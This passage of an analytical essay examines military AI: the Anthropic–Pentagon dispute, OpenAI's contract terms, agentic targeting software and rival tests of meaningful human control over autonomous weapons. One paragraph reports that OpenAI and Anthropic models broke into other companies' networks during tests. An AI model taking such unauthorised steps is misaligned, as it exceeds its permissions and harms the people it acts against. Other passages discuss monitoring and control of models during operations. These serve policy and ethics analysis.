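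The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic had forbidden. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would cover far more of the sense-think-act loop than Amodei's exceptions. The court opinion, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, fits Amodei's account better because it describes only the bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance, which Anthropic kept after loosening its other terms for national security work.

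### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is that nobody may use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause it quotes is narrower. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and is forbidden to let it "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. How much the clause rules out therefore depends largely on other documents, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed,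 so the Pentagon could not loosen the clause by rewriting its policy. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* contrasts this with the approach of Anthropic, which sought explicit bans whether or not the government considered the uses legal.

The word "independently" is a further limit. If an officer types "clear the ridge" and a model picks the targets for a dozen drones, a lawyer could argue that the officer is directing the drones.

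OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the clause. It keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes programs called classifiers that check how people are using the model, and it has security-cleared employees "in the loop". These seem to be engineers who help the military use the system and researchers who improve it. OpenAI does not describe them as approving strikes, so "in the loop" is vague in the way Wilson and colleagues complain about in *Humanwashing*. The Intercept reports that a version of the contract dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands, and that the government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight".

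Another clause is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. Neither side has published the final text.

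### The position in December 2026

In March the Pentagon formalized its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two laws, and ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one.

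The appeal judges rejected Anthropic's claims that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. They held that the law required only that Hegseth's decision about the security risk be reasonable. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The latter is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the company never objected to particular operations. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the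 military's version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

A model that refuses a request is a little like Arkin's governor, since both can block what the user wants because of choices developers made long before. But a lawyer can read the governor's rules, while a model learns from training when to refuse, so nobody can be sure in advance which requests it will turn down. Even a commander who agrees with the company's ethics has reason to worry about that. OpenAI's control over its safety stack gives the company a similar power over what its model will do, and OpenAI advertises this control as a safeguard.

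As of December 2026, Anthropic remains excluded. It asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing. Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic, arguing that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

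Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the military had agreed to use models and services from eight other suppliers, including xAI and Google, on classified systems. OpenAI still says that it bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it also supports legislation on such weapons, arguing that companies should not settle these questions alone.

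### Does a model in a data centre stay out of weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because they run only in the cloud, on computers that the user reaches over a network. It says such a weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning that the model runs on the device itself.

The first step assumes that the whole control loop is inside the weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish self-contained autonomy, in which one machine carries the sensors, computer and actuators, from distributed autonomy, in which several connected machines share them. A Harpy is an example of the first and a Patriot battery of the second, though distributing the parts did not make the Patriot's automatic mode less automatic.

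Suppose a remote model takes two seconds to receive a picture and reply. In that time, an attack drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 40 metres and a truck doing 50 kilometres an hour covers 28, so the model would be too slow to steer the drone into the truck. But it could choose the truck while the drone was still five kilometres away, with more than four minutes left to fly. It would send the drone a position and a picture, and a simple tracker on board would guide the drone to the truck. In the test that NPR watched outside Kyiv, a pilot selected a car and then let go of the control stick. If a remote model made that selection instead, the whole system would select and attack targets without a person, even though the large model ran only in a data centre.

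Where a model runs still matters in other ways. A jammed drone cannot connect to a data centre, which is why drone makers in Ukraine and Russia moved their software on board. A cloud-only rule therefore keeps a large model out of a drone that searches without a link. A company that runs its own model can also monitor requests, change its filters and cut off the service, which it could not do with a copy inside a drone.

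OpenAI says that because it runs the model itself, it can verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. That depends on how much it can see. If the military asks the model to rank 40 vehicles by threat, the request may look the same whether the answer goes to an analyst's screen or to a program that launches drones. To tell which, OpenAI would have to know what the customer's other software does with the answer. Its engineers on site may know, and the blacked-out section on oversight may cover this.

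| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Does a cloud-only rule prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A remote model drafts a list and a commander chooses from it | A person, from the model's proposals | No |
| A remote model assigns targets to armed drones | The model | No, though other terms may forbid it |
| A drone searches with a large model on board | The model | Yes |
| A drone searches with a small model from another maker | The small model | No |

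The last arrangement does not need OpenAI. Ukrainian drones already run small recognition models on cheap chips, and The Intercept mentions a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones with Nvidia processors. A large model could still help without running on the drone, for instance by labelling the footage that trains the small one. It would then replace the person who decides whether a pickup truck counts as a military vehicle, a decision made months before anyone launches the drone.

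### From camera to motor in one network

Moving software on board raises a separate problem if developers also change how the software works. In the drones described so far, a recogniser or a pilot marks an object, and another program steers towards the mark. An engineer can record the label, score and threshold, and a person can approve the label before the steering program acts on it.

Developers can instead train a single network that turns camera images into motor commands, an approach called end-to-end learning. One way is to train it on recordings of human pilots, using the pilots' commands as labels. The trained network computes new rotor speeds from the images many times a second.

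Such a network learns from recordings of pilots, so nobody writes a rule like "if military truck, then dive", and the network need not contain a variable that holds the label "military truck". It may have learned to dive at army trucks, as the pilots did, or at whatever is in the middle of the road, which would look the same in most of the recordings. Testers can try it on new images, and researchers can search its internal numbers for patterns that correspond to trucks. But the software has no threshold to raise, and there is no moment when it has picked a target but not yet begun to fly at it.

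An approval step needs that moment, and so does Arkin's governor, which could not evaluate a stream of rotor speeds. Brooks's robots also connected sensors to motors without a central plan, but engineers built each layer by hand and knew what it was for. Designers of an end-to-end drone could restore a checkpoint by giving the network no control over the warhead's firing circuit, so that a separate recogniser or a person has to arm the warhead.

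### Software that recommends targets

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military "decision support systems", software that ranks options, to the 1970s, when they relied on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones, such as MetaConstellation from the American company Palantir, learn patterns from data. MetaConstellation combines information from satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and social media. Its models detect vehicles and buildings, and Palantir claims it can alert users when conditions they have set are met and answer questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

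Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017, is the best-known product that helps to identify military targets. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that Maven had switched away from Anthropic's models months earlier. He said its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok "way faster". Poland bought Maven in November, and its defence minister promised that the servers and data would stay with the Polish forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that the location of the servers does not determine who writes and updates the software. Whoever changes the model behind Maven may change which buildings it shows to Polish officers.

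Such software is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, because a person chooses the target and orders the strike. The strike may come hours after the recommendation, which leaves far more time for checking than the minute a Patriot crew had. The person may be able to request another drone pass, ask a lawyer or call someone who knows the street.

How much of this happens depends on the length of the list. Suppose software proposes 200 targets a day and a review team works for eight hours. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the team can examine 40. The ranking then determines which 40 targets people consider, so whoever designed it has made a large part of the choice. If a commander wants decisions on all 200, the team has 2.4 minutes for each and will be more inclined to accept what the machine proposes. Wood and colleagues mention this automation bias, as well as "action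 bias", a tendency to act rather than do nothing.

Reviewers can remove a wrong entry from the list, but they do not see the information the software left out. If it discarded a report that a family had moved into a warehouse, the entry for the warehouse looks as reliable as the others.

### How an agent differs from a fixed loop

A language-model agent works out its own steps, whereas the recommendation systems described above follow steps that engineers laid down. As Davidovic (2026) explains in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a language model receives an order in ordinary words, breaks it into smaller tasks and calls on other systems, such as databases, cameras or drones, to carry them out. It then checks the results and repeats the process if the goal has not been met. It also keeps a memory of earlier steps.

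The cycle resembles Shakey's, but Shakey's planner worked from logical statements and a fixed set of routines, so an engineer could check what each step assumed. An agent has to interpret its goal before it can plan. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent might detect that three cameras picked up a trace of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and answer with a probability. With older software, someone would have had to anticipate the request and program for it.

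Her other examples involve more discretion. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" could set itself tasks such as watching the area and coordinating interceptors, then reorder them when a new radar track appeared. If its stored records showed that a similar track once preceded an ambush, it might treat a quiet area as dangerous. Two situations that look identical to an officer could then lead to different recommendations, and the officer might not know whether the difference came from a useful record or a mistake. Language models' output is also usually partly random, which weapon designers have tended to avoid.

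Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a command system called Lattice that combines data from thousands of sensors and can assign tasks to autonomous weapons, but she finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. Her references include a 2026 New Atlas report on Fury, a platform described in the headline as bringing "agentic AI" to battlefield drones. The Pentagon's intentions are clearer, as its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its Defense Innovation Unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people command autonomous vehicles in plain language.

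The Intercept notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during tests. These incidents support Amodei's claim about reliability better than anything in his statement. The models had no weapons, but a commander would not want an agent that takes unauthorised steps towards a goal to control a dozen armed drones.

### Whether the final order is enough

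Davidovic's main claim is that agents take over initiative and interpretation in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent takes the initiative when it decides whether to gather more evidence or ask a person. A written rule might tell it to ask whenever its confidence is low, but if a language model applies the rule, the model decides what counts as low. An agent interprets when it works out what an order means and which of two conflicting reports to believe. These decisions often explain why one truck was hit and not another. Davidovic thinks human judgement must at least be a key part of that explanation, and concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage lethal operations.

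She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but she thinks this is too remote from a particular strike to explain it. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works, but it would process so much so quickly that only another AI system could keep up. The third, and the most important in practice, is that a person still orders the strike.

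She replies with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was seen near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out that a video supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is innocent. The prosecutor signed the papers, but to explain the mistake we would look at what the officer left out. A commander who approves a target from an agent's summary is in the prosecutor's position.

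The analogy shows that a final signature can be worth very little, but not that it always is. Commanders have long relied on summaries from human staff who leave things out, and a good prosecutor asks whether there is an alibi. Davidovic also states her minimum in two ways, sometimes requiring human judgement to be a key part of the explanation and sometimes only a part. An officer who rejects one recommendation in five after looking at fresh video easily meets the weaker version, and may well meet the stronger one for the strikes he allows. Her conclusion holds best for an officer who sees only what the agent has selected.

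One difference between a human staff officer and an agent does support her argument. If the officer drops a report, the commander can ask him why, and a court can ask him again later. An agent will also answer that question, but nobody can be sure that its answer describes what actually led to the omission.

Davidovic thinks human control can still reduce the risks of simpler software, such as recognition programs on one-way attack drones. Her view implies that a planning agent in a data centre may replace more human judgement than a recognition program inside a weapon. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind OpenAI's cloud-only rule.

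She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and proposes better testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the result, and some parts of the system that no language model interprets. An ordinary program could, for example, block every command to a weapon until a named officer had confirmed it. It could also show the officer the original video and any reports the agent had set aside. This would slow strikes but give the officer something to check the recommendation against.

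## Tests of meaningful human control

A commander who signs off on an AI agent's summary has taken part in the decision to strike, but if Davidovic is right, the commander may have decided very little. Since 2013, people who want more than formal approval have asked for "meaningful human control". They disagree about whether a person has to exercise it while planning the attack, when launching the weapon, or just before it fires at a particular target.

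### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group, writes that it coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The words "meaningful human control" appeared earlier, in a 2001–02 article on future warfare that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*.

Article 36 demanded meaningful human control in response to a contradiction in British policy. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes a minister who promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 defence ministry doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and said this would be legal if the control system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. Article 36 replied that a person always sets some parameters of a mission,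 so if that counts as human control, the minister's promise does not rule out anything.

The group wanted a treaty that requires control over each attack, with three minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have information about the target area, the effects the weapon will have there, the aims of the mission and why the system suggested a particular object. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

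Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premises that most people reject a machine that applies force without any human control, and that pressing a button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in a substantive sense. These premises leave open a very wide range of other arrangements.

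These papers did not require a person to choose every object that a weapon hits. Article 36 (2014) discusses sensor-fused weapons, which search a small area for a signal such as engine heat and fire at the first match. The commander chooses where the weapon searches but not which vehicle it hits, and a tractor or a school bus might match. The group thought a commander can know what else is at risk if the area is small and the time is short. It complained that neither manufacturers nor armies had published which civilian objects fit these weapons' target profiles.

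The laws of war require a human judgement about each attack, so how often a human must judge depends on what counts as one attack. If a state could describe a month of autonomous hunting across a province as a single attack, one judgement would cover all of it. In 2016 Article 36 accepted that an attack may involve several targets, but insisted that it must be limited in space and time, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

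### A drone over a bridge

An invented case makes it easier to compare the tests. A company commander must hold a bridge against an armoured column she expects that afternoon. She launches a drone with four small missiles to patrol 12 square kilometres of farmland on the far bank for 30 minutes. Its target profile, which the software learned from pictures, covers armoured vehicles and military trucks. When a vehicle matches, the drone sends a picture to an operator and fires ten seconds later unless he vetoes the shot. It still fires at matching vehicles if jamming cuts the link.

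A reconnaissance flight 20 minutes before launch showed an empty road. But people live on two farms in the area, and about six civilian vehicles an hour normally use the road. In the 22nd minute the software matches a truck that belongs to a farmer. The operator looks at the picture, is unsure, and does nothing.

### Sharkey's levels of control

Noel Sharkey, chair of an academic group that campaigns for robot arms control, checks whether a person is involved immediately before the weapon fires. An article from ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, lists the five levels of control he uses. The examples here are weapons and software described earlier.

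| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | A pilot who locks an FPV drone on to a truck |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | A commander who works from a software-generated list |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | A sentry gun in approval mode |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the attack | A Phalanx in veto mode |
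| 5 | Nothing after launch | A Harpy |

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, judges these levels by the psychology of human reasoning. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and when they reason quickly they tend to accept whatever is on the screen and overlook what is missing. He therefore prefers level 1 and accepts level 2 if the person has the time and information to deliberate. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, and he also rejects the levels with less human control.

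The drone over the bridge is at level 4 and moves to level 5 when jamming cuts the link, so it fails the test. Requiring the operator to approve each shot would only move it to level 3, which still fails. It could pass if the operator watched live video and chose among the vehicles himself.

Sharkey's reasons fit the experiments on automation bias, but the levels group very different situations together. Level 4 includes both a gun that guards one ship against missiles and a drone that searches farmland for half an hour. Level 3 includes both an operator with ten minutes to study one person at a fence and an operator with five seconds and a blurred picture.

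### Rules that vary by weapon and setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly altered version of the levels but do not think that one level suits every weapon. They think human control must stop malfunctions from harming civilians, allow someone to be held responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They argue that a milder form of control can meet these requirements for a few weapons, such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

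Their default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part would specify what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would specify the level of control it needs. They suggest that level 3 could be enough when planners already know and have mapped the target, or in a desert or on the high seas where there are no civilians. Level 4 would be only for defensive systems like the Phalanx. Loitering, swarming and software that learns its decisions would always count in favour of the higher levels.

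The exception for defensive weapons does not cover the bridge commander's drone, even though she is defending a bridge. The summary of Amoroso and Tamburrini's report gives her some support, because it describes systems that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles". But the full text restricts the exception to exclusively defensive functions, and all its examples are systems that stop incoming shells, rockets or missiles. Her drone flies out to attack vehicles with people in them. It also loiters, and it learned its profile from pictures, so it needs level 1 or 2 control and fails the test.

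They reach a similar verdict on a real weapon, the British Brimstone missile, which can search for vehicles inside a box its user has drawn. They consider it a borderline case because it can't loiter, and firing it without good reason to expect a target would waste it. But they would not grant an exception, because no person picks the vehicle. They contrast this with a salvo fired at a line of tanks that someone has already identified, where the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. Rules of engagement in Afghanistan prohibited the Brimstone's autonomous mode, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that lets a person select the target with a laser.

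Rules of this kind fit real weapons better than a single level of human control does, but they are easier to exploit. States would have to negotiate an exception for each type of weapon and use, and each state would have a reason to call its own weapons defensive.

### Limits before launch

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the Red Cross, consider that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from that moment it directly endangers everything in the area that fits its target profile. The people who plan and launch the attack must then be reasonably certain of its effects and able to limit them as the law requires.

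One proposal combines three kinds of control. Users can restrict the weapon by limiting its types of target, its area and its operating time, and by making sure they can deactivate it. They can control the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary, which requires awareness, time and means that a Phalanx operator may lack.

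Boulanin and colleagues share Sharkey's doubt that software can calculate when harm to civilians is excessive. They add that the facts can change after launch, such as when soldiers leave a house and it stops being a lawful target. Some experts at the workshop behind the report thought better technology could eventually solve such problems, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the software is. But both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum.

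For the commander at the bridge, the farm traffic is the main problem. If civilian vehicles arrive independently at an average of six an hour, the chance that at least one enters during a 30-minute flight is

1 − e^(−6 × 0.5) = 0.95, or 95 per cent.

A ten-minute flight reduces the chance that a vehicle enters the area to 63 per cent, and a five-minute flight reduces it to 39 per cent. A vehicle that enters is hit only if the software matches it and the operator does not veto the shot. Still, she can infer little about the next half hour from the empty road she saw before launch, so the drone as launched probably fails the test.

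She could save it by restricting the profile to tracked armoured vehicles, excluding the farms and the road that serves them, limiting each flight to ten minutes, and checking the area again before each launch. A farmer's truck would then neither match the profile nor be in the search area. But the drone would also miss the column's supply trucks and any tanks that came by the farm road.

### Control spread over the targeting process

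Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argues that control is spread over the whole targeting process, not held by one person at one moment. Armed forces set objectives, investigate possible targets, choose weapons and estimate civilian harm long before anyone fires. A pilot who releases a guided bomb at given coordinates may never see the target, and depends on analysts and lawyers who examined it earlier. Much ordinary bombing would also fail a test that required the pilot to understand everything about the target.

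Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a similar position, supported by the Dutch government, that commanders exercise control in a "wider loop" when planning an attack. They accept that this can work when the target is known in advance. But planning cannot cover a target that nobody knew about, and a loitering weapon may meet conditions quite different from those at launch.

Ekelhof's description of military practice is convincing, but a lot of planning does not necessarily amount to enough control. Whether the bridge drone passes depends on how its settings were chosen. If staff officers studied the farm traffic, tested the profile on local trucks and had a reason for choosing 30 minutes, the drone might pass even without the veto. If the commander chose the settings from a menu in two minutes, there was hardly any planning process across which control could be distributed. Even the best staff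 would not have known about this particular farmer's trip.

### Responding to reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person at a fixed point in the loop. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "System" here includes the operators and procedures around the machine. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

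The truck belonged to a farmer, which was a decisive reason to hold fire. The drone could not respond to that reason because its software responds only to a vehicle's appearance, and the operator could not make up for this in ten seconds with an unclear picture. The drone therefore fails the tracking condition. It may meet the tracing condition if the commander knew how often farm trucks match the profile, but not if her knowledge came from a sales brochure.

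Under these conditions, an operator who approves every shot can still lack meaningful control, while an unsupervised weapon could in principle be under meaningful control. This makes the account more flexible than Sharkey's levels but harder to apply. An inspector can see whether a drone waits for approval, but checking whether it responds to the right reasons would require testing it in a great many situations and deciding how many failures are acceptable.

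### Why the verdicts differ

Two changes to the drone make the disagreement clearer. In the first, the area, time and profile stay the same, but the drone fires only after the operator approves. In the second, the veto stays, but the commander applies the tighter limits. The verdicts come from applying the tests to an invented case and are not taken from the papers that propose the tests.

| Test | As launched | With approval | With tighter limits |
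|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably fails, because one launch covers several attacks | Passes if the operator has enough information | May pass if the ten minutes count as one attack |
| Sharkey | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Fails, because civilians live there | Fails |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Probably fails | Uncertain, because the traffic remains | Probably passes |
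| Ekelhof | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails | Depends on what the operator can see | May pass |

The tighter limits reduce the danger to the farmer more reliably than an operator's approval would, but they don't change the level of control on Sharkey's scale. If the aim is to make the effects predictable, limits set in advance can sometimes replace a decision about the particular vehicle. A weapon restricted to ten minutes over empty fields and a target profile for tanks may be safer than one whose tired operator approves whatever he sees.

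But Amoroso and Tamburrini also appeal to human dignity. They argue that people under attack by an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side. This applies to the crew of a tank as much as to the farmer, so reducing the search area does not answer it. However, some human attacks also deny people this chance, as when a pilot bombs coordinates through cloud. Boulanin and colleagues allow that ethical concerns may justify stricter limits on weapons designed for use against people.

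### Whether the phrase is too vague

A post on the legal website Just Security warned that, without a definition, meaningful human control could be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, it said, the phrase moves the debate on to what "meaningful" means. UNIDIR noted that it is also unclear whether people are supposed to control the weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. The bridge commander could claim to control the system because she can recall the drone, even if nobody made a real decision about the truck.

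Article 36 replies to critics of the word "meaningful" that "appropriate", "sufficient" or "effective" would be just as vague until states work out what kind of control they require. The group meant the phrase "meaningful human control" to start that discussion. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a benefit in the ambiguity, because it helps governments with different positions keep talking. It also lets them avoid the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins, which has proved very hard to settle.

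This is a good answer to people who only want a different adjective, but it is less reassuring about governments that endorse the phrase and then adopt whichever test their own weapons pass. Article 36 made much the same complaint in 2013 about the British promise of "human control".

### A norm from existing weapons

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts make a different objection in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems. They argue that decades of practice have already set a low standard for human control. As armies and navies automated these systems, operators came to supervise software they could not fully understand, often with too little time to question it. Governments came to treat this role as normal without openly debating it. A new weapon that gives its operator ten seconds to veto an attack therefore seems consistent with existing practice.

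The Phalanx and the Patriot bear them out. Article 36 foresaw part of the danger in a 2014 paper, where it warned that claims of better sensors could lead armies to let weapons operate alone over ever wider areas and for longer. But it also recommended existing weapons as a guide for judging new ones, which would set the standard too low if current practice is already too lax.

One reply is that a low standard for one job need not spread to others. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a human veto as sufficient for guns that stop incoming missiles, but keep a much stricter default for everything else. One of their reasons for the exception is that nobody has so far disputed that such weapons are lawful, but Bode and Watts see that lack of dispute as the problem. The Phalanx's narrow and urgent task is a better reason, though a government would have to make that case again for each new weapon.

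Practice can also become stricter, as it did when the Brimstone missile got a mode in which a person selects the target. Article 36 wanted governments to explain how they control their existing weapons so that others could judge whether that control was good enough. Bode and Watts's persuasive argument about air defence is a strong reason not to treat long use as proof of adequate control, but it does not show that every future weapon will inherit the same standard.

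### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea of control altogether. They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They think it seems paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then supervise them this closely. Such close supervision slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy will try to jam.

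Hepworth and colleagues propose treating the machine more like a subordinate. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who suggested writing advance instructions for weapons on the model of the directives patients leave for their doctors. Hepworth and colleagues tie the term to mission command instead.

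Their example is an imaginary robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, asks the robot to put concealment before speed, and tells it to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. On the way it slows to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The robot tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of it partway through and approves.

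This behaviour is sensible for an ambulance, and a human driver would do the same, but it is riskier in a weapon. Suppose the commander at the bridge tells her drone to stop the column and to ask before it leaves its 12 square kilometres. A vehicle that matches the profile drives out of the area while the link is down. If the drone may exceed its limits to serve the mission's purpose, it can follow the vehicle into a village that nobody has checked. The limit would stop applying just when nobody can supervise the drone. The proposal would be much safer for weapons if it made some limits absolute.

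The evidence for the proposal is thin too. An earlier assessment by Bunker found that several principles of mission command, including understanding the commander's intent and taking disciplined initiative, applied only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change most of these ratings to "yes", based partly on recent advances in AI and partly on a fictional story they wrote themselves. They concede that mutual trust is impossible with a machine, and that nobody has yet properly defined or measured a machine's understanding in a human-machine team. They also overlook the Harpy when they say it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon that has been successfully deployed.

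Human control does not have to mean continuous supervision, which will often be impossible. The limits on targets, area and time that Boulanin and colleagues describe work without a radio link. "Command" adds to these limits permission for the machine to interpret the order, and on Davidovic's argument, people should keep that judgement themselves.

### The responsibility gap

If a soldier had knowingly shot the farmer, a court could try him for murder, but with the drone it is harder to say who is guilty. The responsibility gap, or accountability gap, is the worry that an autonomous weapon may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while nobody deserves the blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini trace it to a 2007 article by the philosopher Robert Sparrow.

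The responsibility gap arises because the commander, the operator, the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon all contribute to what it does. Each can say that their own part was small and that the weapon behaved unpredictably. To convict someone of an international crime, a court has to find intent, knowledge or recklessness, and it may find none of these in any of them.

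Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that people make the chain of decisions leading to a weapon's use, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Someone is indeed answerable for any war in which a weapon is used. But a court needs more than a list of people who took part, because everyone on the list may have acted reasonably on the information they had.

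The view that an attack begins at activation narrows the gap, because it gives the commander at the bridge legal duties at launch. She has to check what the drone may hit, take precautions and refuse to launch if she expects excessive harm to civilians. Boulanin and colleagues support this view with an older discussion of landmines, in which military lawyers generally felt that a mine counts as an attack as soon as it directly endangers someone. On a rival interpretation, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, and by then there may be no person making a decision.

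Whether the commander is to blame for the farmer's death depends on what she knew. If she knew that farm trucks often matched the profile and that several would probably pass, she was reckless, and there is no responsibility gap. If she had chosen the tighter limits and a farmer had driven an old armoured vehicle across a field, his death would probably be an accident of a kind that also happens with artillery. In a more difficult case between these two, the manufacturer reported a false-match rate of 1 per cent, but the rate for local farm trucks was 20 per cent because the tests had not included them. The commander relied on the reported figure, the testers followed their procedure, and the operator had ten seconds and a poor picture.

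Activation gives investigators a person to start with in that case, but it does not make the commander guilty. Blaming the operator would be worse, since he had the least time and information. The tracing condition handles this better than activation alone, because it requires someone who really understood the weapon. An army could require this before the flight by testing the profile on local vehicles and allowing only people who had seen the results to launch the drone. If the commander then launched it over a road full of trucks that the drone could not tell apart, she could no longer say that the software had surprised her.

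## US policy and the Geneva talks

These tests of human control come from academics, campaigners and research institutes, and no army has to pass them. American forces instead follow Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. States have discussed an international rule in Geneva for 13 years. In November 2026 they agreed to work on one for two more years, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

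### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, track them, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact.

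A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as one model of tank. A commander who sends a weapon after a column that a scout has just reported is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. The weapon would be autonomous if the commander sent it after any tank in the valley. Under the directive, setting a target profile does not count as selecting a target.

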